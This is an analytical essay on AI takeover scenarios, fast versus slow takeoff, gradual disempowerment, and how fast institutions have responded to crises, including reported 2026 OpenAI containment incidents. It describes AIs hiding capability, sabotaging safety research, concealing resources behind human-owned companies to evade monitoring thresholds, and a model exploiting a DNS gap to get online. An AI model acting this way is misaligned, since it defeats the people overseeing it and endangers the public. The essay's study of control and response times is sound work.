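Exponential growth bias is the tendency to treat compounding growth as if it added about the same amount in each period. Researchers have documented it since the 1970s, even among people with advanced education in mathematics, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review.

The COVID-19 pandemic allowed psychologists to study the bias during a real emergency. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports a study from March 2020, when American cases were doubling about every three days. Americans recruited online estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth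 by 45.7%.

In a second experiment, a short warning about this mistake made the estimates more accurate and increased support for social distancing. In a third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later. People who worked it out in three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than people who predicted the final number directly, and supported distancing more. The evidence that support changed is weaker than the evidence that estimates changed, with p-values for support of about 0.02 in both experiments.

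Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, found that people underestimate exponential growth less when they are told the doubling time instead of the daily growth rate. They gave 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, a scenario with 974 cases growing by 26% a day. That leads to about a million cases in 30 days, but the median estimate was 15,000, and 90% guessed too low. Other students were told that cases doubled every three days, which is the same growth rate. Their median estimate was 256,000, and 67% guessed too low.

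The bias nearly disappeared when the researchers asked students how long it would take to reach a million cases. Students who were given the doubling time had a median answer of 30 days, which was correct, and only 21% thought it would take longer. The median was also correct for a slower epidemic that took 80 days, which is harder to guess than 30. Knowing about the bias did not protect students from it.

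### Two errors that need different corrections

People underestimate steady change because they forget where it started. Early in exponential growth, they may be right that little has happened so far, but they underestimate what comes next. The table below shows how wrong a straight-line forecast can be for an AI whose share of the world's resources doubles every year. The forecaster assumes that each year's rise will equal the previous year's.

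| Share now | Rise over the past year | Forecast time to reach 50% | Actual time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.05 points | 998 years | 9 years |
| 1% | 0.5 points | 98 years | 5.6 years |
| 10% | 5 points | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| 25% | 12.5 points | 2 years | 1 year |

Comparing the present with a much earlier date corrects the first error but may not correct the second. If an AI's share of the world's resources grows from 0.001% to 1% in ten years, the thousandfold increase is more revealing than the gain of about one percentage point.

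Treating every small increase as the start of explosive growth would also be a mistake. Something that grows by 10% a year is at first hard to tell from something that gains a tenth of its original size each year. After three years, the first is 1.33 times its starting size and the second 1.30 times. After 30 years, the figures are 17 and 4. Much exponential growth also levels off, as the growth of empires did. A warning system that ignored this would raise many false alarms, and the feedback experiments suggest that people would then be slower to raise the next alarm.

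### Thresholds fixed in advance

These findings support choosing a threshold before anyone knows when the measurements will reach it. A written number doesn't change the way a person's idea of "threatening" can, and a fixed baseline year prevents each year's change from becoming the new normal. Officials could also report the expected time until the threshold is reached, since people estimate that more accurately than future size. None of these experiments tested such a policy, so the case for it is inferred from how individuals make mistakes.

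The threshold has to leave enough time to act. If a response takes R years, the hostile power's share doubles every D years, and it becomes unstoppable at a share u, the response-window formula gives the highest safe threshold:

threshold = u / 2^(R/D)

If u is 50% and a response takes two years, the threshold is 12.5% when the share doubles every year, 3.1% when it doubles every six months, and 0.2% when it doubles every three months. A threshold chosen while growth is slow can therefore be far too high once growth speeds up, so there should be a second threshold for the growth rate.

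Institutions can avoid some of these errors because they keep records. METR could compare Anthropic's progress in 2026 with its progress in 2024 because the earlier benchmark scores still existed. But Britain's appeasement of Hitler showed that noticing a danger isn't enough. A threshold is more useful if governments agree in advance on how to respond when it is crossed.

None of these experiments involved an adversary, and an AI that hides is a harder problem. Unlike lakes and viruses, an AI might try to stay below a threshold, for example by holding its resources through companies that appear to have human owners. Monitoring would then have to use measurements that the AI can't easily falsify, such as physical inspections of data centres and chip deliveries.

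The wording of a threshold also matters. Anthropic's threshold for acceleration has a fixed baseline, which protects well against drift. But it depends on whether AI is a plausible cause of the speed-up, and people can disagree about that long after the speed-up has been measured.

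## Scenarios of AI takeover, from days to decades, and the dispute over which is worse

Most ideas about how people would respond to an AI that hides its growing power come from written scenarios, because there is no historical example. Five influential scenarios range in length from a few years to several decades, although some decisive steps take only hours. In the scenarios that end in mass killing, people lose their last real chance to intervene well before most of the deaths. Writers who argue over whether a fast or slow takeover is worse therefore disagree mostly about what people would do before they lose that chance.

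### Five scenarios

Yudkowsky and Soares's story has the fastest beginning. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a fictional company called Galvanic has its new model, Sable, work on mathematics problems for sixteen hours on 200,000 processors. According to the quotations in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a person would need 14,000 years to get through Sable's thoughts if each unit were worth one English word. During those hours Sable starts to think in something like a language of its own, and an alarm that Galvanic had tested on earlier models fails to go off. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that was unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention.

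Sable later gets copies of itself running outside the company, Galvanic. It explores many ways to gain power, according to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, and then releases a highly infectious virus that seems mild at first. The survivors need AI to find treatments and do the jobs of those who died, so they voluntarily give it more computers and machines. The best chance to stop Sable comes before it has copies outside the company, when Galvanic sees nothing wrong.

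The warnings in *AI 2027* are much easier to see. In September 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain finds that its model Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when "noise" is added to it, which suggests it had been using part of its ability to sabotage the work. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo in October. Congress issues subpoenas, and 20% of Americans call AI the country's most important problem. But a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then builds a successor to serve Agent-4's own interests, and the successor soon advises senior officials. December is "probably the last month" in which people could have kept control, so they have about three months to respond, and the mass killing comes two and a half years later.

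In the scenario's other ending, two committee members change their votes, the committee decides 6–4 to slow down, and humanity survives. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, told Luisa Rodriguez in a September 2025 interview that even this ending was a "terrifying path" and not one to aim for. A sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only a month behind, which would make a pause even harder to justify.

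Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AIs could defeat humanity without being smarter than people. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates Karnofsky used, a company that had just trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces. In this scenario, most copies would behave well while people installed them throughout the economy, because an early attack would be hopeless. Some would use money, deception or threats to get people to set up servers for them on property that officially belonged to humans. Once they had a base that was safe from shutdown, the AIs could build up their forces and then act together.

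This plan requires an enormous number of AIs to keep a secret. Copies of one model might not need to discuss the plan, because they would all reach the same conclusion. But investigators could isolate a few copies and compare their answers, which is how OpenBrain catches Agent-4 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts with the much more ordinary observation that machine learning is good at pursuing goals people can measure. Police can count reported crimes more easily than they can tell whether people are safe, but an AI that aims to reduce reported crime might suppress complaints. People fix such problems for a while, until the systems become too complicated to understand. Because people really are getting richer, even experts can't agree on whether things are going badly, and there may never be a moment when everyone recognises that they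 are.

In the second part of Christiano's scenario, some AI systems seek influence and behave well only because this gets them more of it. Eventually a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes many automated systems to fail at once. The influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating, because society can no longer recover. Humans could also lose control without violence, if generals give an order and the machines ignore it. Christiano adds that people who deal promptly with every small failure may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade governments to act.

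Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any plot to seize it, even if AI improved steadily and each system did what its user asked. Companies, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people because it was cheaper or better.

| Scenario | Duration | First visible sign | Last chance to intervene | New technology required |
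|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Hours for the AI to turn against its makers, probably years to replace people | Perhaps none before the pandemic | Before copies run outside the company | AI that can outwit its makers and do advanced biology |
| *AI 2027* | Almost three years from first warning to extinction | Signs of sabotage in September 2027 | December 2027 | Superintelligence, then a robot economy |
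| Karnofsky | Not stated: a long build-up, then open conflict | Scattered incidents of AIs causing trouble | Before the AIs have a secure base | Human-level AI in huge numbers |
| Christiano | Years of decline, perhaps with a sudden collapse | Small failures and a vague sense that something is wrong | Before society is too dependent to survive a mass failure | Capable AI throughout the economy |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not stated, plausibly decades | A falling share of income from work | Unclear, perhaps before states stop needing their citizens | AI that outcompetes people at nearly all work |

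The faster scenarios depend on strong claims about technology, such as that an AI could fool every monitoring system its makers build. The slower ones can work with weaker AI, but they require many companies and governments to keep using it for years after things start to go wrong. The usual explanation is competition, since anyone who stops first falls behind. Different evidence would therefore weaken each kind of scenario. If robot factories needed decades to grow, *AI 2027* would be much less plausible, but Christiano's scenario would hardly be affected. A lasting international agreement would remove much of the pressure in the slow scenarios, but it wouldn't stop an AI that had already escaped.

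### How people could lose influence without being conquered

According to Kulveit and colleagues, societies serve their people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and partly because societies need people to do the work. The second reason is easy to overlook because no society has ever been able to do without human labor.

In the economy, companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and most people have money because companies need their work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to workers for more than a century. If AI did the work instead, most people would lose their wages, and companies would have less reason to make what they want. Competition would push firms to replace staff, since they can copy an AI for the price of the computing power and don't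 have to pay it a minimum wage. The change could also start before AI was ready, because young people might stop training for jobs they expected to disappear, which would give employers even more reason to automate.

People might still get richer. Suppose their spending starts at 70% of output. If output then grows 20-fold while their spending doubles, their share falls to 7%. They live better than before, but most of the economy serves other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford the necessities, though entertainment might remain very cheap.

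The argument about culture is more speculative. Ideas and customs spread from person to person, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear along with them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as an imperfect guardrail. AI could weaken it by writing, recommending and repeating ideas, which would then no longer need human followers to survive. One small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. AI could also produce new forms of manipulation faster than people learn to resist them, while societies are still working out how to deal with social media.

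States have needed their people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even autocrats in South Korea and Taiwan had to educate their populations to compete economically, which helped both countries become democracies within about two generations. States funded mainly by oil revenue depend less on their citizens and are often less responsive to them. A state funded by taxes from AI companies might become less responsive for the same reason. Soldiers and police can also refuse to fire on a crowd, which has ended several dictatorships. Automated forces would remove that check, and AI surveillance could stop most protests before they began.

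Kulveit and colleagues don't say how long this would take. They quote an estimate by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually hand over control after human-level AI arrives and go extinct as a result. Critch put most of that probability between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths in the following decade. This is one person's judgement, but on his timeline a "gradual" takeover could take 10 or 20 years.

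### Why one safeguard may weaken another

Using a healthy part of society to correct a failing one may only move the problem, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. If people lost their wages, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would turn an economic problem into a political one, because people would depend on the government for their living when it no longer depended on them for taxes.

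The same thing can happen with culture. A government that protected people from manipulative AI would need more power over what they could read and say, and could use that power to avoid criticism. Giving voters more direct control over the government would guard against this, but it would also make the state more vulnerable if AI was shaping what voters believed. Companies could spend their growing profits on influencing both government and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades.

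The proposed remedies have a similar weakness. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support human work. Most of these measures would reduce the benefits of AI, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the temptation to evade them. If only one country adopted them, it might protect its citizens' influence at home but lose influence abroad. Kulveit and colleagues concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

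The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who are no longer needed will be powerless. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful groups of voters in many democracies. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil without becoming less democratic, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. Shareholders can also control a company without working there.

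Kulveit and colleagues can reply that pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who would object if a government mistreated them, and that Norway still needs its people for nearly everything except drilling for oil. On ownership, they cite England's landed aristocrats, who started the industrial revolution with most of the wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. These replies show that the protection might fail, but not that it would fail everywhere or permanently, and the outcome would be an existential catastrophe only if the failure were permanent.

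### What a scenario can and can't show

A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent, but not how likely it is. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only about an 11% chance of happening. But readers often find a story more likely when it has more detail, because the detail makes it feel more real.

Yudkowsky and Soares state in *Resources for Part II*, an online supplement to their book, that the story of Sable "isn't a prediction" and that any particular path is unlikely. They argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it. They may be right, but one story can't establish this, so the case that the outcome is likely has to rest on the book's other arguments. A review on the legal website Lawfare finds that these leave three questions open: how hard it is to align an AI, whether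 a misaligned one would succeed in taking over, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman AI. The company Mechanize is harsher, complaining in an essay quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* that the book offers parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence.

*AI 2027* was meant to be accurate, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It still describes the task as impossible and the result as one of many possible futures. In the scenario, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at everything within 2027, but *AI 2027* says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. A year of the scenario's progress could therefore take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years, which would greatly affect people's ability to respond.

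### The case that faster is worse

The most common view is that a fast takeoff is more dangerous because people can't correct their mistakes in time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that by default people won't have time for "extended deliberation and slow trial and error". Christiano also expects the problems in his scenario to be worse if progress is relatively fast, though having several years would not reassure him.

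Suppose researchers need four months to find flaws in an AI, work out the causes, retrain it and test it again, and each such round removes half of the remaining flaws. A three-year takeoff allows nine rounds, which leave about 0.2% of the original flaws. An eight-month takeoff allows two rounds, which leave 25%.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* adds that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, because researchers would have the relevant systems in front of them instead of guessing what they will be like. The post concludes that starting takeoff sooner could be worthwhile if that made it slower. This is risky because starting sooner would not guarantee a slower takeoff. A takeoff that begins slowly may also speed up, as METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic suggests. It found that the company's models were improving on well-specified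 tasks about twice as fast as before.

The calculation above also assumes that researchers can see every flaw. If 1% of the flaws are invisible to them, that 1% will remain after nine rounds or a hundred, and the AI could pass every test while still having its most important flaw. Repeated correction might even make things worse because, as Christiano points out, if people give more influence to systems that seem honest, then seeming honest becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

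Defenders of a slow takeoff can answer that researchers would also use the time to improve the tests. In the slowdown ending of the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, researchers train a lie detector on Agent-4's known lies and question isolated copies of it until their stories conflict. Extra time does help if people get better at detecting deception faster than AI gets better at deceiving them. If the AI improves faster, a longer takeoff mostly makes people overconfident.

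### Whether pace matters against a much stronger AI

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, because a failed attempt would kill everyone. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of their book, the journalist Clara Collier objects that this argument depends on a sudden leap in ability. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she argues, people can learn from a series of weaker systems. She notes that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the level of a "village idiot" and Einstein's, but it has spent years there.

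Max Harms, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the initials of the book's title). He points out that Sable can't improve itself much and doesn't become vastly superintelligent until people have lost control. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion. Harms compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid. Earlier space missions would provide useful experience, but people would still have only one chance, because a miss would kill everyone. Similarly, practising on weaker AIs doesn't give people a second attempt at aligning one that can take over.

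In a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier conceded that the review had overstated the book's assumption, but maintained that the story makes sense only if the first dangerous AI is radically different from those before it.

The disagreement is about how much an AI's behaviour changes once it is able to take over. If it changes a lot, the behaviour of weaker AIs is little evidence of what a stronger one would do. Harms suggests that a weaker AI might never think about taking over, because the idea would be useless to it, so the first AI able to succeed might also be the first to plan it. But he calls this uncertain, and thinks the first dangerous AI could also be much like current ones. Researchers can test weaker systems by making a takeover look possible when it isn't, which would provide good evidence as long as the AI could not recognise the test.

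Even if Harms is right, pace matters until someone builds such an AI, because slower progress gives governments more time to prevent it. Harms supports policies that slow AI down, and Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt the development of more advanced AI worldwide. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier writes that mainstream safety organisations see such policies as unworkable and economically ruinous. Harms replies that eight of these chips cost more than $200,000, so the rule would hardly affect ordinary people, who could keep using the AI they already had.

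### How a slower takeover could be worse

A slow takeover gives people time to become dependent on the AI. In *AI 2027*, everyone knows by late 2029 that the machines could overpower humans, but people trust the machines more with every week that passes without an attack. The AI waits because waiting improves its chances of success. Gradual disempowerment involves no attack, so people never get a shock like Hitler's seizure of Prague, which changed British policy.

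People can limit their dependence on AI. Hospitals rely on the electricity grid but keep generators for when it fails, and a slow process gives a society many opportunities to build similar backups for AI. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that backups cost money and give competitors without them an advantage. Hospitals keep generators partly because regulators require it and power cuts happen often enough to justify the cost. A backup against the loss of control to AI might look like a waste for 20 years and then be needed once. Slow dependence is more dangerous than a fast takeoff only if people don't use the extra time to build and maintain such backups.

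In *AI safety as Grey Goo in disguise*, Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risks, thinks that fear of AI has inherited its picture of disaster from grey goo, a scenario in which machines need the atoms in human bodies. An AI that became superintelligent at once would have little use for those atoms, and might keep people alive as a bargaining chip with other AIs. Turchin compares this with the way humans killed the Neanderthals but not the ants. An AI that rose slowly would have to compete with people while they were still a threat, possibly in a war.

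A reply to the post points out that humans have killed far more individual ants than Neanderthals. Ants survive as a group because they need little that people want. The outcome therefore depends on how much the AI's needs overlap with those of humans, and a fast takeoff would leave much less opportunity for compromise. People are also easier than ants to wipe out by accident, because they need farmland and a fairly stable climate. A superintelligence that covered the continents with solar panels could kill people without regarding them as rivals. Turchin's argument is most convincing for a war during the takeover, and much weaker as a reason to expect that people would be safe afterwards.

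In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, the LessWrong writer Raemon argues that a slow and mostly friendly transition could still end badly. The post makes the optimistic assumptions that the first powerful AIs are fairly kind, that defences stop any one of them from seizing control, and that Earth is a protected zone. Raemon still guesses that most biological humans would die or die out within 10 to 80 years, and considers 80 very unrealistic. The reason given is natural selection, because if some AIs try to take as many resources as they can, they and their copies will eventually outgrow the rest.

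If such AIs start with 1% of all resources, and their resources grow by 20% a year while the others' grow by 10%, they will own half of everything after about 53 years. If the rates are 100% and 50%, it takes 16 years. The difference in growth has to last for this to happen, but no AI has to hate people.

Raemon accepts that the kinder AIs could solve the problem by agreeing to restrain the others, but they would have to agree early, while they were still dominant, and the agreement would have to last. A commenter preferred to "muddle through", because planning for a future nobody can foresee might make matters worse. Someone who saw the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could not have predicted most of their effects. This is a fair warning against grand plans, but people had generations to adjust to steam power, and steam engines did not compete with them for control.

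### The case that slowness gives society time

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the adjustment to AI to take decades too. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate the invention of AI methods from their use. Companies have to turn a method into products, reorganise their work and satisfy customers and regulators, and they are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control of AI much as they control other risky technologies, through audits, monitoring and systems that fail safely. They recommend making society more resilient instead of trying to stop one particular disaster.

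*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study from the same year, examined whether AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered diseases or deliberate damage to the climate. It could not show that AI would be able to do so in any of these ways, but it could not rule it out either. An AI would have to aim for extinction, gain control of important physical systems, keep itself running without human maintenance, and deceive people for long enough to finish. This would be very hard and would probably take a long time, which would give people a chance to notice and respond.

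AI can spread much faster than electricity did, because it runs on computers and phones that people already have. But people can use it without giving it authority. In 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but people were still involved in most of the changes. So far, this fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view fairly well.

Gradual disempowerment is a more serious challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor, because in that scenario adaptation is the danger. A company that has fully adapted to AI may no longer need its staff. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that companies have good reasons to keep people in charge. For example, a firm whose self-driving cars kill pedestrians faces lawsuits and loses customers. That incentive works when the firm that takes the risk also pays for the damage. But when a thousand firms each replace a few more managers, no single firm is responsible for the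 overall loss of human influence, so none has much reason to prevent it. Slow adoption would help only if governments used the time to pass laws that address the combined effect.

The RAND study leaves out the possibility that, as in the infrastructure argument, an AI could seize power first and keep people alive to maintain the machines. Most of the long process that RAND describes would then come after the point of no return. RAND could answer that AI would also need time to seize power, since it would have to control physical systems and deceive many people, though this would probably take less time than extinction.

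### What surveys of researchers have found

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers who worked on AI safety or governance, and 75 replied. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to be the cause. The scenarios included a superintelligence like the one in Bostrom's book, both parts of Christiano's scenario, a war that AI had made worse, and deliberate misuse. The researchers disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their estimates.

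The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Clarke and his colleagues carried it out more than two years before ChatGPT and more than four years before Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. The respondents had chosen to work on the risks of AI, so they were not typical of AI researchers. But the survey shows that even people who took a catastrophe seriously did not agree on what it would look like.

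In 2023, AI Impacts surveyed a much broader group of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question described an argument for a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. About 53% of those asked gave the argument at least a roughly even chance of being right. When asked what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, about 35% chose a slower rate than the current one, 38% a faster one, and 27% the current rate.

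These answers don't settle whether a fast takeover would be worse than a slow one. Someone may want faster progress for its medical benefits, or because they think a takeover is very unlikely at any speed. Neither survey asked how long a takeover would last, or how much warning people would have before it was too late to stop it.

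## How quickly people have responded in exercises and real incidents

To stop a takeover, people have to detect it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Crisis exercises mainly show what delays the decision. Real incidents show how long responses take, from seconds for an automatic trading halt to about forty years for replacing vulnerable cryptography. No capable adversary resisted the response in any of these incidents, so people would probably respond more slowly to a hostile AI.

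### What slows decisions in exercises

The research organisation RAND runs two-hour exercises about crises caused by advanced AI. RAND's Girven counts 52 sessions using nine scenarios, played by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. The sessions total more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per session.

In Robot Insurgency, the scenario closest to a takeover, rogue AI agents carry out a cyberattack, and players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions. Players thought a successful response would depend on preparations made before the crisis. They wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan, none of which a government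 can create during an emergency meeting. A later report with the same main title (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws similar lessons from a scenario about AI and dangerous viruses. It proposes better early warning of outbreaks and playbooks for officials.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, by Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, describes two other obstacles in RAND's European exercises. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis, and governments knew only what the AI's developer chose to tell them. The second problem has already occurred in a real incident. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes health insurance statistics. The authorities did not hear about it until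 September, so they could not begin to respond for about three months.

Other games cover much longer periods. In *Intelligence Rising*, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, players act as elected officials, technology executives and their advisers over the coming decades, so a choice that takes a few minutes at the table may represent years of policy. Across 43 sessions in four years, the people who run the game found that races between developers made the simulated world less stable, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their countries.

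The AI Futures Project's exercise, which can take more than six hours, also includes a player who acts for the AIs and draws their goals at random, so the other players can't be sure whether the AIs are misaligned. In one session, the US government was unusually worried about AI and unusually competent, and the humans won easily after it led an international agreement to pause development. In another, China was the worried and competent country, the other players behaved as people would normally expect, and the AIs won easily. One participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. Two sessions are weak evidence, but they suggest that recognising the danger isn't enough if the country that recognises it can't stop the others.

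These games cannot reliably measure how long a real decision would take, because the organisers set the time limits. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers argued for six days about the Soviet missiles in Cuba before he announced a naval blockade, and several changed their minds during that time. A two-hour session is too short for this kind of deliberation. Players also know from the invitation that the crisis involves AI, which spares them much of the work of detecting it, and they lose nothing if they shut down a simulated economy.

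The referee also has to judge within minutes whether an unusual plan would work, and a human playing a superintelligence is limited to ideas a human could have. The exercises are therefore useful for finding missing plans and powers, but they are poor evidence of who would win.

### Responses within seconds or minutes

The table separates the three steps in the real cases.

| Response | Time to detect | Time to decide | Time to act |
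|---|---|---|---|
| Trading pause in the flash crash, 2010 | About four minutes into the steep fall | None, because the rule already existed | Immediate |
| OpenAI stops one training run, September 2026 | 12 minutes | 2.5 hours, including the time to act | Not known separately |
| OpenAI's halt system, November 2026 | Not included | Not included | Up to 35 seconds |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models, September 2026 | 12 minutes | Up to five days | Work resumed 11 days after the incident |
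| White House accord on AI, 2026 | No single warning | Not known | Three to four months, if companies meet the deadlines |
| Cryptography that resists quantum computers | Danger known since 1994 | 30 years until the first standards | About 11 more years |

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm's program began selling $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. It sold in proportion to trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading firms bought and resold the same contracts among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Prices began to plunge at about 2:41. At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software detected that the next trades could set off a cascade of further price falls, and stopped trading in the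 contract for five seconds.

The pause was long enough for buyers to return. The original program kept selling until 2:51, but futures prices were already rising. Many individual shares had no such protection and kept falling for several more minutes. Some sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

The pause worked quickly because the exchange had decided in advance when to stop trading, so nobody had to understand the crash first. Regulators approved automatic pauses for individual shares five weeks later, but did not publish their full explanation of the crash until the end of September. In 2015, almost five years after the crash, US prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large orders that day that he never meant to complete. Economists dispute how much these orders contributed to the crash.

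The trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012 show what can happen when people have to find the cause of a failure themselves. Faulty software began sending millions of unwanted orders when the market opened on 1 August. The firm's systems had already sent staff 97 emails about an error, but nobody had acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the servers where it was working correctly. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

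OpenAI now has a faster way to stop its own models, using a central system that tracks the jobs in which models produce output on the company's research computers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the system among safeguards for every stage from training to public release. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is designed to stop output if the system itself fails. Without that design, an AI would have a reason to disable the system.

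The 35 seconds cover only the last of the three steps, stopping the job. OpenAI has also tried to shorten the step before it, the decision to stop. Training now runs without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If this works as intended, detection will account for nearly all of the delay.

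### The September training run

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, and used the gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about 2.5 hours after the alert.

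OpenAI already had a rule to limit such delays. SecurityWeek reported that, under safeguards introduced in August, staff must pause the activity if they can't prove within 30 minutes that a high-priority alert is false. The rule is sensible because it makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. If it applied to the September alert, staff took five times as long as it allowed. They may have assumed that the automatic stop had worked, which is a common danger when people supervise a system that normally acts without them.

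With a working 35-second halt and a decision as soon as someone acknowledged the alert, the episode would have lasted about 16 minutes instead of 2 hours and 42 minutes. The model would still have been online for 12 minutes before anyone knew.

OpenAI took longer to decide on a wider pause. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's report, which says that it stopped the affected run and "subsequently decided" to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them with tools. OpenAI announced this on 25 September, five days after the incident. Work resumed on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), which counts 11 days of suspension from the date of the incident. OpenAI abandoned training the model that had got online and planned a new run.

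This was fast for a decision that left some of the company's most valuable work idle. The company could make it without asking rivals or governments, and the fault was specific enough to fix and test. The pause is weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had to pause for much longer. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's committee refuses to stop using a suspect model because a rival is two months behind. An 11-day pause would have used less than a fifth of that lead.

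### Responses that take months or years

Governments have more people to consult. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, left important dates to be settled later. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If everyone meets these deadlines, the auditors will be in place within 93 days of the signing and the standards within 124. Hiring auditors is only the first step of an audit, and they may have to start a month before there is an agreed minimum to check against.

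A voluntary agreement avoids the delay of passing a law, but companies can withdraw from it more easily. Attempts to give governments the power to shut down AI moved more slowly. Stan reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill in July that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to slow down or stop. A rival Senate bill would leave the power to shut systems down with the companies, and one senator blocked it in September. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom told officials on 18 September to advance a shutdown mechanism for the most capable models and check regularly that it works. Regular checks would be valuable, because OpenAI learned during an incident that its automatic stop had failed.

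Replacing cryptography is slower still. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a sufficiently large quantum computer could break the methods that protect most internet traffic. No such computer existed, so there was little urgency. The US standards agency NIST asked researchers for replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. In 2022, the US government set a target of completing most of its own switch by 2035. The switch is slow because both ends of a connection must support the new method, and the old one is built into bank cards, cars, factory equipment and satellites that may stay in use for decades.

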